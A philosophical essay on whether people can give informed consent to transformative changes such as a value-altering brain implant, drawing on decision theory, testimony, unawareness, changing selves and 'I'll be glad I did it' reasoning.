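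The figures for harm are less reassuring than they look because they cover only symptoms and medical harms. A person's values can change for the worse without causing any symptoms, so the few people in the pooled analysis to whom this happened might not be counted. Jacobs also mentions three participants in a trial for treatment-resistant depression who showed suicidal behaviour, and he suspects that getting no relief from such a celebrated treatment could add to a patient's hopelessness. These concerns don't seem enough to defeat Villiger's argument for a severely depressed patient, who has a great deal to gain, but they leave a smaller margin of benefit over risk for everyone else.

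Villiger acknowledges that the trials excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders and gave patients far more support than an ordinary clinic might, so he wants researchers to study what happens as that support is gradually reduced. On his account, smokers typically can't give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, because smoking doesn't make their lives bad enough. His evidence is the low rank that people in the smoking study later gave to quitting, which is a poor guide to how badly they had wanted to quit beforehand.

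Villiger's reply therefore applies only to patients with a bad starting point, trial evidence, and a favourable balance of risks. Ruth doesn't have the bad starting point. She is closer to Paul's example of a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering surgery that would let him see. His music and his way of living have grown out of his blindness, and he likes his life. Villiger contrasts him with his own patients because the saxophonist has something he values to lose. Ruth has her choir and her oldest friends to lose. If there are former users, she can at least put rough numbers on *p* and *q*, though it is unclear whose values should set *b* and *h*. If she is the first recipient, she has no numbers at all.

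### A right to find out who one will become

Ruth's ignorance may not be a defect. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Farbod Akhlaghi (2022) argues that people have a moral right to discover who they will become by making transformative choices, and that others may try to stop them only if something outweighs that right. He told the University of Cambridge that it is very important to be able to see that the person we have become is the product of our own decisions. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he works, he accepts that it can be permissible to offer factual information to someone who asks for advice.

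This gives Ruth a claim that doesn't depend on what she knows, because if she already knew who the implant would make her, she would have nothing left to find out. Being healthy and being the first to get the implant don't weaken her claim, so the right Akhlaghi describes covers her at least as well as it covers a depressed patient in a trial.

But this is a right against interference, and Ruth needs more than that. It would explain why her sister may not hide her car keys on the morning of the operation, but not why a surgeon may cut into her head, which still requires valid consent. It also doesn't seem to oblige anyone to help. If only one surgeon in the world can fit the device, that surgeon's refusal would keep Ruth from finding out just as effectively as hiding her keys would, but few people would say it violated her rights.

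*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of Akhlaghi's account of this right, starting with the charge that it has no epistemic advantage over its rivals. The charge has some merit, because Akhlaghi's rule can face the same problem as a rival rule that lets friends step in when a choice would turn out badly. Friends couldn't follow the rival rule because they don't know how a transformative choice will turn out. But if they may step in only when Ruth's right is outweighed, they will often have to weigh that right against how badly her choice might turn out.

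In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) defends a companion right not to undergo transformative experiences. He bases it on self-authorship, the idea that people should shape their own lives. On his view, someone who declines to change affirms the choices that made her who she is. If both rights exist, Ruth may have the operation or refuse it, and neither right gives the surgeon a reason to recommend it.

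### Institutions in place of information

The last view focuses on the setting in which Ruth decides rather than on what she understands. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, Etye Steinberg (2024) discusses people who accept the terms of an AI service that can later change how it operates. They can't know what they are agreeing to when they accept. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and holds that it makes informed consent to certain kinds of AI impossible. But people also face radical ignorance in other areas where they seem able to consent. Steinberg's explanation is that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy in the right way.

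Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, shows what such protection might look like for abortion. He draws on Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson's notion of "scaffolded consent", in which social and institutional supports help people decide under uncertainty. The supports he lists include timely care, accurate and unbiased information, counselling that doesn't steer, protection from coercion, and the removal of needless procedural hurdles. Ruth's might also include an ethics committee with no ties to the manufacturer, a surgeon who owns no shares in it, and a rule that nobody else gets the implant until doctors have followed her for some years.

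None of these supports requires anyone to know how the implant will turn out, so the institutional view, unlike Villiger's argument, can apply to the first recipient. It is less clear that the supports make her consent valid. Dougherty points out that some duties of disclosure exist to keep professionals accountable to the public, and that breaching one of these doesn't invalidate anybody's consent. In his example, a political candidate illegally hides a donation and then accepts a dinner invitation from a neighbour who would not have invited the candidate had they known. The candidate has done wrong but is not trespassing, because the neighbour's consent is still valid. An independent ethics committee might likewise be very valuable without being part of what makes Ruth's consent valid.

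Most of these supports also guard against pressure and dishonesty, and Ruth faces neither. An institution could do more for her by letting her withdraw. Someone who dislikes how an AI service has changed can often close the account. A regulator could give Ruth a similar option by requiring a slower device that surgeons could still remove after a month, and by requiring them to ask for her consent again before the month ended. She would know much more by then, though she might already have begun to care about different things.

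## What can be known beforehand, and how this shrinks as the change grows

Ruth may be able to learn more before the operation than premise 3 allows. Under premise 3, she can find out what life with the implant is like, and what she will then value, only by having it. But knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing how good or bad it is, and Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa base their reply to Paul on this difference in *Expecting the Unexpected*. Few people know what it is like to spend a year in a maximum-security prison without human contact, but nobody needs to try it to be sure that it would be awful.

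They describe several ways of judging an experience one has never had. One is to rely on testimony. Suppose Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, reads about a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Entry is free, and thousands of customers have had some very rare experience inside, which every one of them says they greatly valued. Mary has no idea what happens in there, but she should obviously go in if she can. Another way is to watch how others behave. A dog chasing a ball along a beach is plainly enjoying itself, though none of us will ever know what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from resemblance. If you have hated every intensely salty food you ever tried, you probably won't like Vegemite.

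Ruth can use all of these unless she is the first recipient. Watching former users may help her more than listening to them, since the implant itself may have made them glad they got it. A user's brother who has not had the operation can tell Ruth whether the user still comes to Christmas and is kinder or colder than before, and he judges by values the implant has not altered. Resemblance also helps a little, because Ruth's work as a court interpreter, listening in one language while speaking another, must be a faint version of following several conversations at once.

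Some philosophers go further and say that people can imagine transformative experiences in advance. Petronella Randell points out in *Familiar transformative experiences* that, if so, it is unclear how these experiences could be epistemically transformative at all. Whether the term applies hardly matters for Ruth's consent, which depends on how much she can find out beforehand. She seems able to find out some things but not everything.

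### Averaging over what one might come to value

Evidence of this kind is usually mixed, but decision theory can handle mixed evidence. A gambler is normally unsure what will happen but sure how much she would like each prize. Someone considering the implant is unsure both what will happen and how much she would like it. Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015) proposes treating both uncertainties in the same way. How much she will value an outcome is a fact she doesn't know yet, so she can list the possible values, give each a probability, and take the weighted average.

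Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives an example about adopting a child. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. A prospective parent who knows only this, and whose application is certain to succeed, can take those percentages as her own probabilities:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

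If she values staying childless at 0, she should narrowly decide against adopting, even though 70% of parents gave a positive number. Counting how many people were glad isn't enough, because the unhappy ones may be very unhappy.

No real figures exist for Ruth's implant, so the following numbers are only an illustration. On a scale from 0 to 100, suppose that staying as she is counts as 50. From what she has learned about former users, Ruth thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that she will value the changed life at 80 and a probability of 0.4 that she will value it at 20:

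0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56

That is higher than 50, so the operation is a reasonable choice unless she is quite averse to risk, and she has worked this out without knowing what it is like to have the implant. One objection is that Ruth gives the 50 now but would give the 80 or the 20 after her values had changed, which leaves open which self's values should count. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa add that some goods, such as the freedom to pursue your own projects and the joy of watching your child grow up, may not fit on one scale. Ruth's friendships and her future interests might be just as hard to compare.

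Premise 2, which says that what the changed life is like is material to her decision, is too broad. It is material when knowing it could change the decision, as in the illustration. Suppose an oracle could tell Ruth in advance which of the two results she would get. She would have the operation if the answer was 80 and stay at 50 if it was 20, so deciding with the oracle's help is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 on average. That is 12 points more than she can expect without the oracle, and information worth that much is surely material. But if someone offered her a few dollars to spend a year in solitary confinement, a vivid sense of what the confinement was like would make no difference, because she already knows enough to refuse.

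Paul accepts that people can do this calculation but thinks that someone who decides whether to become a parent from statistics about other people is no longer choosing from their own point of view, and that the choice is inauthentic. Pettigrew compares relying on these statistics to an ordinary use of evidence. Suppose you read that 70% of a large random sample of people like you value parenthood highly, and you become 70% confident that you would too. You then learn that everyone in the sample disagrees with you about almost everything else. You would give up your 70% confidence, which would make no sense if you had been deferring to the majority. Pettigrew concludes that you were using the survey to learn about yourself.

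This seems right, and it also gives Ruth a reason to be cautious. The first people to volunteer for a brain implant may have been restless and fond of gadgets, with few old friends to lose. If so, their reports are a poor guide to how a contented choir member would feel after getting one.

Even good statistics can leave an individual unprepared. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 22-year-old who wanted surgery to straighten a nose damaged in a sporting accident. The doctors explained that it is hard to guarantee the expected result, and that people are more often dissatisfied with nose surgery than with many other cosmetic operations. In one study, 77% of nose patients thought the operation had been worth it, against 93% for tummy tucks and 83% for facelifts. The operation succeeded, but six months later the patient regretted it because it "wasn't what I expected it to be like". The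 77% figure may have been accurate, but the patient couldn't have learned from it which group they would end up in, or what being in the unhappy group would be like.

### When the probabilities are missing

Averaging needs probabilities, and the evidence may not supply any. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The question is how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers think the right answer to such a question is a range of probabilities, though Elga disagrees.

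If Ruth is the first recipient, a range may be the best she can do. Suppose the probability of the good result could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The value of the operation then runs from

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26

to

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74

Staying as she is counts as 50, the middle of the range. She will refuse if she plans for the worst case and accept if she hopes for the best, so her decision depends more on her temperament than on what she knows about the implant. More animal studies might narrow the range a little, but animals can't report whether they have stopped caring about their friends.

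Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon discuss a starker version, in which someone must choose between two "mystery doors" with almost no information about what is behind either. A reviewer suggested that the person could assign each door a very wide range of values. They reply that if a genie were offering the doors, the range might be too wide to be useful, and that it may be better to call such a choice neither rational nor irrational. Ruth knows more than this person does, because her surgeon can rule out many outcomes and one of her options is the life she already has.

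But Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa are right that missing probabilities are an old problem with no special connection to transformation. They separate not knowing *what* an experience is like from not knowing *which* of several experiences you will have. If you are unsure whether you will get wet on the way home, you have only the second kind of ignorance, because you know what rain is like. Much of what troubles Ruth as the first recipient is also of the second kind, and doctors could reduce it by operating on other people and following them up.

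### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of possible results. Ruth's list has two entries. A real one would be longer, but it would probably still leave things out. *Unawareness* is the technical term for not having an outcome in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure how likely it is.

Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), give the example of a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep digging the plants up by hand. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might become a pest and eat native plants. The example is based on a real episode in the 1920s, when the moth did what people hoped, though some other introductions of this kind in Australia went badly. Similarly,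 the idea of global warming had never occurred to early industrialists, so they had not accepted it as a small risk.

Steele and Stefánsson apply this idea to Paul's cases in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022). They argue that these choices seem so peculiar because the person doesn't know what the possible outcomes are, and that ordinary uncertainty is too common to explain this. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had never thought of, in which she can still function reasonably well. She may also discover that an outcome she had thought of, such as spending time with other people, divides into better and worse versions depending on how sociable her child is.

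This makes Ruth's position worse, though not hopeless. She can't assign a probability to an outcome she has never thought of, but she can suspect that her list is incomplete and add a final entry for "something else", which Steele and Stefánsson call a catch-all. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead given each outcome she can name, but still decide against it because of outcomes she can't name. Steele and Stefánsson think this is consistent with maximising expected utility.

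In the illustration, suppose Ruth reserves a probability of 0.2 for "something else", and the other 0.8 goes to the results she has listed, which average 56. Writing *x* for the average value of the unlisted results, the operation is worth

0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × *x* = 44.8 + 0.2*x*

This exceeds 50 only if *x* is above 26. If she reserves just 0.1, the operation is the better choice unless *x* is below −4, which would be worse than anything on her scale. So a lot depends on whether she reserves 0.1 or 0.2, and it is hard to see what would justify either number. Past surprises from new technologies are a good reason to reserve something, and probably more for a brain implant than for a new kind of hip replacement, but nobody can be much more precise than that.

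Steele and Stefánsson suggest a way to value outcomes that a person can't yet describe. Ruth should ask how someone exactly like her, except more aware, would judge the outcome. If she isn't sure, she should average over the judgements that person might make. They restrict this rule to cases where the person's awareness grows without any other change that would make her a worse judge, and they accept that it may rarely apply. It is hard to apply here because the implant might show Ruth new things and alter her preferences at the same time. When a former user says that medieval land records are fascinating, he may have noticed something that Ruth is missing, or the device may have given him a taste for land records. Ruth has reason to defer to him only if he has noticed something, and he may not be able to tell which happened.

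### Four ways for a change to be large

A change can be large in at least four ways. It can take a person far from anything she has experienced, shift her values a long way, or be impossible for her to undo, and there may be few people, or none, who have been through it and can tell her about it. These don't always occur together, and they affect her knowledge differently, so the consent gap may not simply grow with the size of the change.

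*Distance from past experience* makes it harder for a person to predict a new experience by comparing it with earlier ones. Distance alone doesn't make prediction impossible, as solitary confinement shows. Parenthood is also very different from childless life, but a kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some grounds for expecting to like it.

*Distance in values* makes testimony harder to use. Ruth can still learn what former users do all day, but the further their values are from hers, the less she can infer from their gladness about whether she would be right to want that life.

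*Irreversibility* mainly increases how much the person consenting needs to know, because it prevents her from learning by trying and makes mistakes more serious. It doesn't reduce what she could know beforehand.

*A lack of predecessors* probably limits what she can know beforehand more than anything else. It removes both testimony and observation, leaves her with a range of probabilities that can't settle her decision, and makes it more likely that her list of outcomes is missing something important. Even quite modest changes can have this problem. The first customer to enter the Mystery Closet had no testimony to go on, even if the experience inside lasted only a minute.

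Suppose a hundred people get the same permanent implant, one after another, and talk freely about it afterwards. The implant changes the hundredth person as much as the first, but the hundredth knows much more beforehand because she can learn from earlier patients, while the first had none to learn from. So the gap in what a person can know beforehand doesn't depend only on the size of the change. For new technologies, it is still a fair rule of thumb that bigger changes leave bigger gaps, since the most drastic changes also tend to be the ones nobody has tried.

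### How well people predict their own changes

Psychologists have studied in some detail how people predict their own future, but their findings don't show that people predict small changes in themselves well and large ones badly. That pattern would be direct evidence that less can be known beforehand about larger changes.

The best-known research is *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The researchers measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked how much they had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people a decade older. At every age, people believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They were also willing to pay too much for future chances to enjoy things they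 currently liked.

If this is right, Ruth may underestimate how much the implant will change her, but she may also be wrong to think she will stay the same without it. In ten years she might have left the choir anyway. The 50 in the illustration is then also an estimate of a life she hasn't yet lived, although that life is probably closer to her present one than life with the implant would be.

Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories of their past selves and had no data on how much anyone had changed. People may exaggerate how different they used to be. David Berreby, a science writer, reports a statistical objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that your favourite food will change in the next ten years, and the same for your favourite music, hobby,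 friend and holiday. If someone asks about each one separately, your best answer is "no" every time. But if the five are independent, the chance that at least one will change is about 83%, so you could consistently say "no" five times and still expect to change. According to Berreby, only the paper's personality study avoids this problem, because it compares like with like.

Expecting little change can also be accurate. In one study in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect to become more so in the next ten. This looks like the same illusion, but their expectation also fits a meta-analysis of how people actually change, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. Culture may matter too. *Cultural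 Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* compares how much change people in different cultures remember and expect. One explanation it tests is that British people like to think of their present self as the best so far, which leaves little room for improvement.

A newer study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, answers part of Jarrett's objection by comparing people's beliefs with longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time. Its participants underestimated changes in the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and openness, at median rates of 90% to 100%, depending on how the researchers counted change. For health, leisure and social life, and people's sense of themselves, the rates were between 14% and 43%. Yet the personality traits had changed about as much as these other areas, and often more. So the error seems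 to depend more on the kind of change than on its size, and people appear to think of personality as fixed even though it changes.

People can also expect a change to be worse than it turns out to be. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis et al., 2005) compared kidney patients on dialysis with healthy people. Both groups carried handheld computers for a week and recorded their mood when prompted. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but the healthy people, when asked to imagine life on dialysis, expected to feel much worse than the patients did. Mood isn't everything, and even cheerful patients may have good reasons for wanting a transplant. But dialysis mainly changes a person's circumstances, which should be the easiest kind of change to picture in advance, and the healthy people still got it badly wrong. They seem to have pictured the machine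 fairly well but failed to predict how they would get used to it.

To test whether the gap grows with the size of the change, researchers would need to compare predictions about small and large changes of the same kind, then follow people to see whose predictions were right. None of these studies does that, and none involves a change as drastic as Ruth's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that research on transformative experience may need to follow people over longer periods to capture lasting changes. For now, the case that the gap grows rests on the argument about missing evidence, because nobody has measured prediction errors growing with the size of the change.

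### Agar and Bostrom on radical enhancement

The largest changes that philosophers discuss go well beyond Ruth's implant. Nicholas Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* defends moderate enhancement but argues against *radical* enhancement, which would improve people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. Agar thinks much of what people value is tied to human experience and limits, and that someone who left those limits far behind could lose touch with it. He doesn't think radically enhanced people's happiness with the result would answer this objection. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, the aliens' victims assure everyone else that they will be content once they have been changed too.

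Nick Bostrom, by contrast, argues in his 2008 essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that it could be very good for some people to gain a lifespan, intellect or emotional range far greater than any human can now have. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, he compares us to chimpanzees, who can't understand what it is like to have human ambitions or friendships. He thinks we may be just as unable to understand what enhanced lives would be like, and sees this as a reason to explore them.

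Both accept that we can't know much about what such a life would be like, but they draw opposite conclusions, and our ignorance alone supports neither. The chimpanzee example shows that a life can be good even if a simpler creature can't imagine it, but such a life can also be bad. The body snatchers example shows that people can be content after a change and still have lost something, but not that every change that leaves people content involves a loss. If the value of the operation could be anywhere from 26 to 74, one person can say "too risky" and another "think what we might be missing" on the basis of the same figures.

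Bostrom and Agar would probably disagree most about the testimony of people who have already been enhanced. Suppose a million people had undergone radical enhancement and were delighted with it. On Bostrom's approach, their delight would be strong evidence in favor of it. Agar might reply that their human values had been replaced, and that more witnesses don't make those new values any closer to ours. He has a point about their delight, but they could also report plenty of facts that human values can assess, such as whether they still look after their children, and those facts might well support Bostrom.

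An asymmetry in consent favours Agar, since a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave someone alone. If nobody knows enough to give that permission, the person stays as she is, even if she is missing something wonderful. Bostrom could answer that people should explore in small steps and learn as they go, which is a good answer if small steps avoid the problem.

### A terrible starting point

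Large changes don't always leave a gap that matters. Suppose a patient faces the same possible results as Ruth but values her present life at 5 instead of 50. Nobody knows the odds, so the operation could be worth anything from 26 to 74, all far better than 5. Even the bad result would be an improvement, so she would have the operation whatever the oracle's answer was. She knows no more than Ruth about what the new life would be like, but she knows enough to decide. Villiger's argument about severe depression is similar, though he relies on trial results and this patient has none.

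So even the widest possible gap need not be an obstacle, as long as the bad result really is better than where she starts. That may not hold once unlisted outcomes are counted. If "something else" includes being in constant pain and unable to say so, a life at 5 might not be the worst outcome.

It also depends on the patient being able to see clearly how bad her situation is. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 57-year-old who inhaled smoke and was burned over 65% of their body in a house fire. A standard scoring method put the risk of death at 84%. The patient at first agreed to some procedures, then began putting off treatment, saying they weren't ready, and eventually refused even dressing changes, although the staff had explained that this would probably be fatal. A psychologist, psychiatrists and an ethicist were involved. No one on the team judged the patient suicidal, and the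 patient never expressed a wish to die. The patient came to regret refusing, but later died of infections. Accepting treatment should have been an easy choice by the arithmetic above, but the patient was still coming to terms with the fire and may have had no settled view of what life was now worth or what it could become.

### Many small steps

Suppose the surgeon offers Ruth ten small upgrades, one a year, instead of one large operation. Each upgrade improves her memory slightly and makes her care about her old friends 10% less than she did the year before. By the second or third, she has a very good idea of what the next one will be like. She agrees every time. After ten years she cares about her friends about a third as much as she did at the start (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). She would have refused that change if the surgeon had offered it all at once in the first year.

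One could conclude that the size of a change doesn't matter, since Ruth agreed to each upgrade before the surgeon made it. If small, well-understood steps are permissible, it seems odd to object to where they lead. People also drift away from friends and religions over ten years, and nobody thinks they have been wronged.

That conclusion is premature if the surgeon knew where the upgrades usually lead. If most people who have the first go on to have all ten, that is material to the first decision, and Ruth needs to hear it before she has any of them. Telling her only about the coming year would not be enough. If nobody could have known, the surgeon has hidden nothing, and each consent looks valid as far as information goes, though Ruth never considered the total change as a whole.

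Each upgrade also changes how she judges the next. If her attachment to her friends starts at 100 points, the first upgrade lowers it by 10. The tenth lowers it by only about 4, because she has less left to lose, and by then she minds the loss less. So each request is easier to grant than the one before, and would be even if the upgrades were making her life steadily worse by the standard she began with.

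As a safeguard, the surgeon could compare Ruth each year with how she was before the first upgrade, not just with how she was a year earlier. Ruth could also set a limit at the start, for example that the upgrades must stop if she goes six months without seeing her oldest friend. By the ninth year, though, she may see that limit as a rule made by someone who didn't know what she was missing.

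## Whether the earlier or the later self's values should decide

Ruth can't permit the operation after it has happened, so premise 4 is right about timing. But the premise also treats her later values as unfit for judging the operation because the implant altered them. That needs an argument, since other things shaped her present values, and nothing guarantees that her present values are better. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), Paul discusses whether someone considering Dracula's offer should go by her current preferences or by those she would have as a vampire. She and her hosts ask the same about people who start using social media.

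To keep this apart from Ruth's uncertainty about what she will come to value, suppose she knows how each self would rate each life on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Changed life | Unchanged life |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 30 | 50 |
| Later self | 90 | 40 |

The earlier self would stay as she is, and the later self would have the operation.

### Letting the earlier self decide

Only the earlier self can accept or refuse the surgery beforehand, but this doesn't mean that only her values should count. Similarly, a mother who is the only person entitled to choose her son's school can still base her choice on what he will enjoy.

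Some philosophers have a more general reason for favouring the earlier self. Yonatan Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* describes philosophers who think a person's current desires are the only basic source of reasons for what she does. Derek Parfit objected that future reasons seem to have some authority now, and Shemmer agrees that they sometimes do.

An example in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) supports Parfit. Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so it would be silly to buy it because of what he enjoys now. A defender of current desires can answer that Erik also wants, now, to have a pleasant old age. But his later tastes then count, because he has to consult them to know what a pleasant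 old age would be. If Ruth wants her later life to go well by her later values, the 90 in the table gives her some reason to have the operation.

A person can also want to have different values. In Pettigrew's example, Giang cares only about serious things, but he wishes he could enjoy a little frivolity, and he expects to learn to if he spends more time with his friend Gail. His present outlook favours the change. Ruth has no such wish, and she likes caring about her choir.

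The earlier self's values seem to have the most authority when she finds the later self's values repugnant. If the implant would make Ruth cruel and make her enjoy being cruel, it is hard to see why she should count that enjoyment as any reason to get the implant.

### Letting the later self decide

The later self has to live with the decision. Ruth might spend a few weeks deciding and forty years with the implant, so it seems odd for the values she holds while deciding to override the values she holds afterward.

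Pettigrew's case of Aneri makes it attractive to rate each life by the values of the person living it. Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and as she is now, police work would frustrate her. But people often take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects to do so if she joins the police. She would then fit police work very slightly better than she would fit the conservation job with her current values. On this view, Aneri should join the police, and Ruth would compare 90 with 50 and have the operation.

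This comparison wrongly favors any change that makes a person easy to please. If a device led its owner to rate a day of staring at a wall at 100, a life of such days would score higher than nearly every other life available.

Ruth will also have a later self if she refuses. That self will be ten years older, probably still fond of the choir, and probably glad she refused, so Ruth can expect to approve of whichever choice she makes. Pettigrew's Cheragh can expect to regret whichever choice she makes. She has a novel in mind that meets her current literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what the novel achieves, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Neither woman can settle the matter by asking what she will think of her choice afterwards.

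### Pettigrew's weighted average

Perhaps both selves' values should count. Bricker (1980) gives an early version of this idea in *Prudence*, where he imagines praising someone after his death for always having acted to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Pettigrew turns the idea into a calculation. He spent years unsure whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued, and in a later post about his book he describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values.

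Each self has a utility for every outcome, and the person choosing should use a weighted average of them. Past selves can have a weight too, but two selves are enough to show how it works. Let *w* be the weight on Ruth's later self, between 0 and 1, so that her earlier self has the remaining 1 − *w*. The two lives are then worth:

changed life: 30(1 − *w*) + 90*w* = 30 + 60*w*

unchanged life: 50(1 − *w*) + 40*w* = 50 − 10*w*

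The changed life scores higher when 30 + 60*w* is greater than 50 − 10*w*, which requires 70*w* to exceed 20, so *w* must exceed 2/7, or about 0.29. With equal weights, the changed life scores 60 and the unchanged life 45. If the later self has a weight of only 0.2, the unchanged life scores higher, by 48 to 42. The threshold is low because the later self prefers the changed life by 50 points, while the earlier self prefers the unchanged one by only 20.

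A description of the project on the University of Bristol's website compares combining the values of earlier and later selves to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. The comparison is limited because scientists who disagree about sea levels are estimating the same quantity, so their errors tend to cancel out when averaged. Ruth's two selves may both be right about what each of them values. An average of their ratings therefore looks more like a fair compromise than a better estimate, and the terms of that compromise need a justification.

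The answer depends on *w*, and it is unclear who should set it. One rule weights each self by how long she lives. Ruth is forty and may live another forty years, so counting her whole life gives each self half the weight, which favours the operation. Counting only the years still to come gives almost all the weight to the later self. Pettigrew also examines Parfit's idea that a person may reasonably care less about a future self with whom she has fewer psychological ties. On that view, the more the implant changes Ruth, the less her later self's approval counts, and a drastic change could bring *w* below 2/7. Both rules are defensible, and they can give opposite answers.

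Asking both selves doesn't solve Ruth's problem either. If her earlier self would set *w* at 0.2 and her later self would set it at 0.9, she needs another weight to average the two numbers.

She also needs a common scale, because ten points from the later self may not represent as strong a preference as ten from the earlier one. If the later self's points are worth half as much, her preference for the changed life shrinks from 50 to 25, and *w* must exceed 4/9 for the operation to come out ahead. If they are worth twice as much, *w* only has to exceed 1/6. One method that Pettigrew discusses, the Zero-One Rule, gives each self's best option a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0. With only two options, *w* must then exceed 1/2, because the rule treats the two preferences as equally strong even if one is mild and the other desperate.

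It is also strange to let the later self's rating of 40 count against the unchanged life, because that self will never exist if Ruth refuses the operation. Suppose instead that Ruth counts only the selves who will exist on each option, and that without the implant she would go on rating her life at 50. She then compares 30 + 60*w* with 50, so the operation comes out ahead only if *w* exceeds 1/3. The threshold changes little, but this method has its own flaw. A device that led her to rate every life ten points higher, including the one she had left, would make the operation look better without making her prefer it any more strongly.

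Averaging is still useful despite these problems. If Ruth thinks any reasonable weight on her later self is above 1/2, and that the later self's points are worth at least half as much as her own, she can ignore most of these problems. But averaging identifies what it would be rational for her to choose, and she could see the result and still refuse the operation. The surgeon would then have to respect her refusal. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew himself observes that philosophers have written at length about what changing values mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

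### Being glad afterwards

People often reason that they should do something because they expect to be glad later that they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a harmless case. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. By "glad" she means that, all things considered, she prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not that she feels happy.

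The same reasoning can go badly wrong, as when a fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. It doesn't follow that she should conceive now, and Harman thinks she plainly shouldn't, since she would be a better prepared mother in ten years. Yet her later gladness need not involve any mistake, because she may recognise that waiting would have been better and still reasonably not wish she had waited.

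Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. Reasonable preferences depend partly on whom you love, which can change. The girl doesn't yet love the child she would have, so she has no reason yet to prefer that child's existence to waiting.

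Harman also discusses parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they know they will love the deaf adult he becomes. She thinks such parents should choose the implant, and admits that this view is controversial. But her objection to their reasoning relies only on the weaker claim that their future love doesn't oblige them to prefer leaving him deaf.

Harman's closest case to Ruth's is about a woman deciding whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. The woman doesn't mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. She knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would come to value these traits. Harman admits that "I'll be glad I did it" may seem like a good reason to join, but she rejects it here too. One fact that Harman thinks defeats such reasoning is that the person will be glad only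 because she can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. This fairly describes many of the implant's users. They needn't be deluded in saying they are glad, and their attachments to their new interests may be reasonable, as the mother's is to her child, but this doesn't show that Ruth should form those attachments too.

A little arithmetic shows how weak their gladness can be as evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks an operation is equally likely to turn out well or badly by the values she has now. Suppose also that 99% of users are glad when it turns out well and 90% are glad when it turns out badly, because the device has altered what they care about. When one user tells her that he is glad, her confidence that it turned out well for him should rise from 50% to

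0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

If he were talking about a holiday, and only 20% of people who took a bad one were glad they had, the same report would raise her confidence to about 83%. She would learn much more from regret. If 1% of users regret a good result and 10% regret a bad one, a single regretful user should lower her confidence to about 9%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Ruth should spend less time with satisfied users and look for the few who have regrets.

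Governments face a related problem when they "nudge" people, or steer their choices without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) reports that Paul and Sunstein later worried that this test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, since they may approve of the nudge only because their values changed.

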